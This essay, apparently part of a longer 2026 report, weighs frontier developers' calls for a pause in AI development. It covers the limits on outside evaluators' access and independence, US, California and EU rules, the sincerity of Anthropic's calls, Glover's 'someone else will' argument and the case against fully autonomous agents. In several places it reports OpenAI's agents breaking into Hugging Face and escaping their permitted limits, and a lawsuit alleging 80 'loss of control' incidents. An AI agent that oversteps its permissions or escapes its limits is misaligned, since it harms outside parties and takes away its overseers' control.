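OpenAI's evaluators have less access. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access, but thezvi objects that they cannot use the company's Slack and that OpenAI limits whom they can speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an evaluator's team. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

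Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already publicly promised more, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI had reportedly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders, so they have a grievance, but the published terms support their complaint.

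OpenAI describes its agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the evaluators get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. That access could be enough to find a dangerous flaw in a model, but it would be much less useful for checking a pause, because METR's first assessment covers a single RL run and might reveal nothing about a second. thezvi notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

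### How independent are they?

The main dispute was over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

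The companies have some reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator who learned how Anthropic trains its agents could be very valuable to OpenAI. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations instead of individual staff, it would rule out a shared auditor, which would be the best way for rivals to check whether everyone had stopped.

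Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR was looking for misalignment and didn't try to verify a slowdown, but the exercise shows that four competitors can accept the same assessor.

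Evaluators still depend on the companies for access, and the companies choose them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of their report, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The investigators said their main conclusions hadn't changed. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

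### Would the US government help?

The US government has encouraged outside checks but opposed the slowdown that they could verify. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord does not clearly specify how the independent reviews should work, so the companies are left to write the terms. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which may well be true because those commitments are weaker than what Altman had promised.

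Tom's Hardware reports that Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". A president who believes that is unlikely to ask Congress for a legal duty to stop, and Ferguson has said that Trump sets federal AI policy. The accord could still matter for a slowdown, because if the companies get used to having auditors inside, a later government could have those auditors check more demanding requirements.

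The US and China have made a little more progress. In September, their governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel. The governments could use it to warn each other about an attack by escaped agents, but it doesn't let them inspect each other's data centres, so they can't use it to confirm that a training run has stopped. The state newspaper China Daily had compared Amodei's plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China would have more reason to accept inspections if it had helped to write the rules.

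### What California and the EU can require

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess the risk from using models internally. This requirement is unusual and directly relevant to AI research by agents. But SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or let the state block a model.

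In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the court agrees, it could order OpenAI to change how it runs its agents, but the order would come long after the incidents and apply only to OpenAI.

The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $2.4 billion at October's rate.

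The EU could therefore hold back several companies' models at once without the companies needing an agreement. It would have much less power over a model that a developer trained in the United States and used only for its own research, because the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. If a company withheld a new agent from Europe but gave it to its own researchers, European customers would be better protected, but the agent could still help develop its successor.

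## Can a company sincerely call for limits on what it is building?

Amodei wants a law under which a regulator could block Anthropic's own models. Some critics think he is advertising. Others think he really wants the law, because it would hurt smaller competitors more than Anthropic. Groups that want development to stop now, such as MIRI and PauseAI, can object even if he is sincere, because they think nobody should be building these systems yet.

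Evidence that calls for limits are marketing can count against the idea that they are an attempt to keep competitors out. A company that only wanted publicity would have little interest in binding rules, while one that wanted to shut out competitors would want them very much.

### Are the calls marketing?

The timing of Anthropic's June call is the best evidence that such calls are insincere. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May, filed its draft listing papers on 1 June, asked for the option of a pause on 4 June, and released two new frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that some observers suspected the company of stirring up hype before the listing.

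A warning about powerful AI also advertises it. Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code could worry readers about AI taking over AI research while also showing investors that Claude was very good at coding. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". By September he was agreeing with Amodei about pacing, which suggests either that he had changed his mind or that OpenAI had adopted the same marketing.

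Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called the June report a "bait and switch". He argued that its evidence came from coding tools that people supervise, while its warning was about AI that improves itself without them. That gap is real, but it is weak evidence about motive, since people often overstate dangers they sincerely believe in.

The November essay looks suspicious because Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the day it appeared, to $106.45, as *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports, making shareholders about $195 billion richer. But by the Friday before the essay, the shares had already climbed 24% from their low of 25 November, and they were still rising on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the delay as bad news for the shares and a forecast of higher revenue as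 one of the day's positive influences. Several cybersecurity companies' shares also rose by 8–12% that day. With so many other possible influences, nobody can tell whether investors rewarded Anthropic for the delay, though they evidently didn't punish it much.

Anthropic's defenders point to the losses it has accepted. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense asked it to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic said in court that this would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, though as the plaintiff it had a reason to give a high figure.

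Fudan University treats even this dispute as Anthropic's branding. It also cites a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, partly to help design offensive cyber operations. That report is a fair reason to doubt how broad Anthropic's principles are. But if losing billions of dollars counts as branding, then probably anything the company did could be called branding.

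The dispute was about how customers use Claude, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would give up money to slow down. The 2026 evidence on its speed is less flattering. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. Amodei published his first call for pacing in the middle of the period METR's data covered, which ran from mid-August to late October.

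A company that calls for limits on the agents it is building may be run by hypocrites, or by people alarmed that their research has sped up. Anthropic invited METR in and gave it internal data, but redacted some details. This carried little commercial risk, because investors may well have been pleased to read, just before the listing, that the company was improving its models twice as fast.

### Are the calls an attempt to keep competitors out?

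Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes regulation to protect itself instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

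The technology adviser Eric Miller gives the most detailed version of the charge in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with complicated compliance rules, and that limits on open models would push their users towards companies like Anthropic. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or slow its rivals to give itself time.

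Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending falls below a set level. Miller's ten-person start-up would be exempt from the November proposals too, and a company rich enough to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested.

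The waiting period would help companies that are behind. If Anthropic had to wait 75 days before using a new model in its research, and a smaller rival didn't, the rival could catch up a little each time. A capability threshold, by contrast, could let rivals catch up with the leaders but not overtake them.

The charge is stronger for open-weight models near the frontier. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, so a regulator would probably demand more evidence before an open release. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, but nobody can judge whether his rules would do that until they are written.

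Sacks's other objections don't depend on Amodei's motives. He compared a regulator to the DMV, the US offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. He also thinks frontier AI is too powerful for a few organisations to control. Kahn answers the worry about regulation by comparing AI to the restaurant industry. Large chains find it easier to comply with food safety rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so AI has much less competition to lose.

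In November, a critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suggested that Amodei wanted the government to stop recursive self-improvement just as Google might be achieving it. A company about to fall behind has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down. But Anthropic first asked for the option of a pause in June, just after it overtook OpenAI to become the most valuable AI developer.

### What would make a call credible?

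An insincere company can call for limits as easily as a sincere one. A signal is credible only if an insincere company would have too much to lose by sending it.

Suppose a pause costs a company *L* in lost business and earns it *B* in trust from customers, recruits and investors. A sincere company also values the extra safety, at *V*. The pause reveals which kind of company it is when

**L − V < B < L**

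Suppose a company would lose $5 billion by pausing (*L*) and gain $4 billion from the public's approval of its caution (*B*), and that a sincere company also values the pause itself at $3 billion (*V*). The sincere company comes out $2 billion ahead by pausing, while an insincere one would lose $1 billion and so doesn't pause. If *B* rose to $6 billion, both would pause. Careful behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a company's motives when the company gains more by looking careful.

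On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged that Anthropic wouldn't let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). The pledge was easy to make because it required no particular action, and breaking it would have few consequences because outsiders can't see what sets the pace. He may well have meant it, but an insincere chief executive would have had every reason to say the same thing.

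His support for a law that binds Anthropic looks like a bigger sacrifice, but at the end of November there was no draft bill and no sponsor in Congress, according to *Anthropic-Aktie*. Supporting the law would be much better evidence of sincerity if a strict bill were close to passing and Anthropic still lobbied for it.

The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than either. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October. If the delay set growth at that rate back by six weeks, the company would earn roughly $14 billion less over a year. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models, but it isn't zero. The company also moved senior researchers away from making its models more capable, which an insincere company would be reluctant to do.

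Anthropic's gain is harder to estimate. If the essay caused the whole rise in the share price, the founders' stake of about 10% gained about $19 billion, and the delay was no sacrifice. But Amodei's sincerity depends on what he expected. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so telling nervous investors that the next model would be late was a risk. The delay is moderately good evidence that he means what he says about safety, though it can't show that he would accept a much larger loss.

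The Straits Times noted that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. We would expect this gap both from a sincere company afraid to slow down alone and from an insincere one that wants credit without giving up much.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

A sincere company can still be wrong to build powerful AI. Part of Amodei's defence is that others will build it anyway. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the same defence in the case of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but points out that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

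This is awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes cases where the results are bad when enough people act in a certain way, yet each person's act seems to make no difference and so doesn't seem wrong. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Jonathan Glover, himself a consequentialist, accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He answers that people often overlook the difference they make.

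The scientist could have done more useful research, while the person who replaced him might not have. If he refuses on principle, some colleagues may reconsider such work, whereas a rejected applicant would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. Refusing also leaves him free to campaign against the research. Glover thinks he could still campaign if he took the job, but would persuade fewer people because many would see him as a hypocrite. The reception of Amodei's essays suggests Glover was right about this.

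Glover also argues that tiny contributions to a harm count. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They begin to feel guilty, so the next time each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the bowls end up just as empty. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. A developer that speeds up the AI race slightly is in a similar position, unless another company would otherwise have sped it up by the same amount.

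Even if another company would build the same AI, it would often do so a little later, and people who want to slow AI down think a short delay is valuable. If Amodei is right that six weeks is a substantial delay, a company that makes dangerous AI arrive six weeks sooner has also made a substantial difference.

Replaceability is therefore a good excuse only when the replacement would arrive at about the same time and do at least as much harm, and when refusing would influence nobody. Glover gives the example of an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects, and contrasts this scientist with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could matter a great deal because people would notice it. The head of a frontier developer is much more like Russell.

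Amodei has a better argument than replaceability, the claim that someone else would build the same systems anyway. He argues that careful building makes the overall risk from AI lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. If he is right, the company doesn't need the replaceability argument, which wouldn't justify its work if Anthropic were raising the risk.

Some people would refuse to take part even if taking part made the outcome better. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the writer's remark that a brave person takes no part in a lie even if the lie prevails, and he is suspicious of it. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks a visitor who refuses in order to preserve his own integrity gives too much weight to himself, because nineteen people who could have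 been freed are shot. Most supporters of a halt don't need the principle, since they think companies like Anthropic increase the danger. But anyone who says that building is wrong *whatever* its effects has to explain why the visitor should refuse.

### Would Amodei want everyone to stop?

If a company builds only because others will, it should want a pause that includes everyone, so it matters that Amodei hasn't said whether he would want one. thezvi, who credits the question to the blogger Scott Alexander, asks him to either endorse an indefinite pause by everyone or say that his other objections are enough to reject it.

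If everyone stopped, Amodei would no longer have to worry that authoritarian states might build AI first. His other two reasons against a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would remain. In January he agreed that a pause by every competitor would be better for the world, but he may have meant a temporary one. thezvi presumes he would oppose an indefinite pause.

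It would be useful to know whether he would welcome a universal pause. If he would, we would expect Anthropic to work very hard to arrange one. If he wouldn't, he can't justify building AI mainly on the grounds that China or OpenAI would build it anyway, and has to show that the benefits are worth the risk.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to one kind of system instead of to frontier AI in general. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later. Their main claim is that the risk to people grows as people hand over more control, and they describe five levels:

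| System | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What each path does |
| Tool call | How to use the available functions | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which step to take, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

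At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block some kinds of harm in advance, for example by stopping the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security breaches its developers never foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that steps which each look safe can combine into something harmful. In 2026, agents caused both unforeseen breaches and this kind of combined harm.

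"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" compares agents with early-warning computers that in 1980 falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found the mistake. If the computers had been able to launch a response themselves, people might not have had time to check.

It's less clear which agents the argument rules out. The online shop's agent writes and runs code, so it counts as fully autonomous in the table. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", and the shop's agent has limited permissions. Under the table's broader definition, developers should withdraw most of today's coding agents, while under the narrower one those agents are acceptable until they escape their limits, as OpenAI's did in July.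 So a developer can't settle how autonomous an agent is just by deciding what it is allowed to do.

Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, and found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That goes too far, because the engineer at the shop saves hours by not approving every command, and companies pay a lot of money for this. They would have a stronger case if they argued that such savings don't justify giving up the ability to intervene, especially when a mistake could hurt people who never chose to use the agent.

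The strongest reply is that people would lose benefits. Cancer kills around 10 million people a year. If a slowdown of the whole field delayed a cure for every cancer by six weeks, more than a million people who might have lived would die. On the other hand, lowering the probability of human extinction by about 0.014 percentage points would save as many lives on average. The choice depends on how likely each effect is, and nobody knows either probability well. Amodei conceded in August that AI companies "haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

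Some of the benefits also don't require full autonomy. An agent could search for new drugs while people approve its laboratory orders and control its access to the internet. Mitchell and colleagues accept agents that leave people some control, so someone who wants those drugs can still agree with much of their argument. The conflict is sharper in AI research, where OpenAI and Anthropic want agents to do more of the work, partly because human review slows it down.

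### What have employees done?

Employees of frontier developers have to decide for themselves whether to take part. Signing the July letter probably required little sacrifice from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies endorsed it. Resigning, as David Robinson did at OpenAI, is a greater sacrifice.

Glover's argument suggests that resignations can matter even when the company fills the job. He wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less", which makes it easier for the next person to object. Amodei's account of recruiting supports this. He says a few candidates' reasons for choosing Anthropic were enough to interest rivals in a safety practice. If so, skilled researchers are harder to replace than the "someone else will" argument implies.

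Employees can also influence a company by staying. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, which outsiders couldn't have raised because they hadn't used the model. But employees who stay can still lose their influence, as three safety researchers did when OpenAI fired them.

Whether someone should stay depends partly on the job. If a safety researcher leaves, the company may hire someone less willing to object. A researcher who makes agents more capable does more to slow the company by leaving, or by moving to safety work, as some of Anthropic's senior staff have done.

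People who stay to influence a company can easily overestimate how much they are achieving, particularly if they own shares in it. They could guard against this by making an if-then commitment of their own. A researcher might decide now to resign if the company releases a model over the safety team's objections, and tell a friend outside the company, who would notice if the researcher later found a reason to stay.
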